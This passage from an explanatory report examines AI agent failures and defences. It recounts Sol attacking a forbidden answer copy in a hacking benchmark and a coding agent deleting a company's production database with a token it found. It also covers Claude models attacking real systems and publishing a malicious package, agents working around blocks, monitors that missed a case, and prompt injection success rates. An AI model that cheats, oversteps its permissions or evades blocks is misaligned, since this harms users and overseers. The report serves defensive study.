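Cheating of this kind requires tools and time. A model that answers one question without tools can guess, but it can't search the test computer for the answer. On a long, difficult task, a model may also fail many times and find that only a shortcut works. OpenAI tested this with the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI put a second copy of the text in the surrounding test system, where it was easier to reach but off limits. Without its production safeguards, Sol made a substantial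 attack on the forbidden copy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did so, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs and failed the rest without cheating.

NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Sol also took unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI attributes this to greater persistence. Persistence also makes long tasks possible. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, reinforcement learning mainly improved recovery from errors. A model that has learned to look for another way to do the task after an error may do the same after a refusal.

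### Deleted data

In April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it hit a mismatch in its login details. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them.

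*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume. The token covered the user's whole account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

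The accounts differ on how bad the damage was. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, reports a 30-hour outage, significant data loss and the deletion of all backups. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only appeared to be unavailable and that the customer got everything back.

The agent could delete the database because a token on the disk gave it lasting access and nobody had to approve the command. The deletion took one call, so it did not depend on a long run. A chat model in a sandbox without internet access could have reported the login problem but not deleted the database. Railway's delay makes such a mistake easier to repair without making the agent more accurate.

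Similar accidents happen outside software companies. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted William Baude's current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude, who teaches at the University of Chicago, recovered them through Dropbox. The originals would have been safe if he had uploaded copies to a chat instead.

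### Hours without a person

The length of the run and the absence of a person mattered more in four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026. During security exercises, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human messages.

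In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with clearer evidence, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

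Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. Still, a long-running agent could act for hours on an early mistaken belief that, in a chat, a person would have seen in the next reply.

### How common are these failures?

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many agents had the same access as the one at PocketOS that week and did no harm. Cyera, which sells data security, collected 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That number would be alarming if agents had done 10,000 jobs, but very small if they had done 100 million.

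Striking cases also get the most attention, even when they are hard to verify. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* is based on a Reddit post that its author later deleted. Ordinary failures can go unreported. For example, a weekly report that counts refunds as sales will never make the news, and the person who receives it may not notice the error.

Anthropic's investigation is unusual because it includes the number of runs searched. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three of the four incidents. A second scan covered 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In that scan, a model reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. Four in 481 million would be a misleading incident rate, because most of those runs probably had no way to reach the internet.

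Monitoring can also show how often unwanted actions occur. Anthropic reports that one group of these actions, all aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored for Mythos 5.1. At a rate of 0.01%, 10 million outputs would include 1,000 such actions, more than enough for a steady stream of case reports.

### Approval before actions

The simplest defence is to make the agent ask the user first. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, with and without a policy on when to get the user's approval. The table shows how often the result was harmful or unauthorized.

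| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra, which did better without it than Sol did with it. It helped most with purchases, where the need to ask is easy to detect. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because a model that doesn't detect a leak won't pause. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

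Approval takes time, and in the earlier forty-step job it took two-thirds of the 20 minutes. Anthropic also finds that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests. In its alternative, Plan Mode, the user approves the whole plan before the work starts. This reduces interruptions but protects less against actions the agent comes up with halfway through, as happened at PocketOS.

A second model can review actions instead. Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made this kind of automatic mode the default in Claude Code for several subscriptions. In Anthropic's tests on the three incidents it had studied most closely, its classifiers would have blocked two. A separate monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's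 tool use for customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

Blocking an action is effective only if the agent doesn't find a way around the block. After a reviewing model had blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did. When the barrier was an ordinary error such as "access denied", Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the agent at PocketOS responded to its login problem in much the same way.

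### Restricted networks and isolated text

A network restriction doesn't rely on the model's judgment. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But without internet access, the agent can't install software or use online services. Allowing only a list of permitted sites is a compromise, but data can still leave through one of those sites, as it would have in the GitHub case.

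Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that has the tools. In the shop example, a model with no tools could read each customer's email and return one of five labels, such as "late delivery" or "refund". The agent with access to the accounts would receive only the label. A malicious email could cause a wrong label but could not give the agent a new instruction. However, the agent would miss anything that didn't fit a label, such as a customer's warning that a lamp had caught fire. Willison points developers to research on such designs, but notes that it doesn't help users who combine tools themselves.

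### Training models to resist injection

Companies also train models to ignore planted instructions. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models with 1,810 attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. When the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, at least one attempt succeeded 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide, because OpenAI tests its models with the automated attacker it developed for training.

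The success of an attack can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted programming environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached 86% after ten, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

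Newer models resist attacks much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in a broader Gray Swan test. Gray Swan used a different set of attacks for Astra, so the 2.0% and 8.5% don't show which model is safer. Willison argues that even a defence that stops 95% of attacks is inadequate, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions until one version works.
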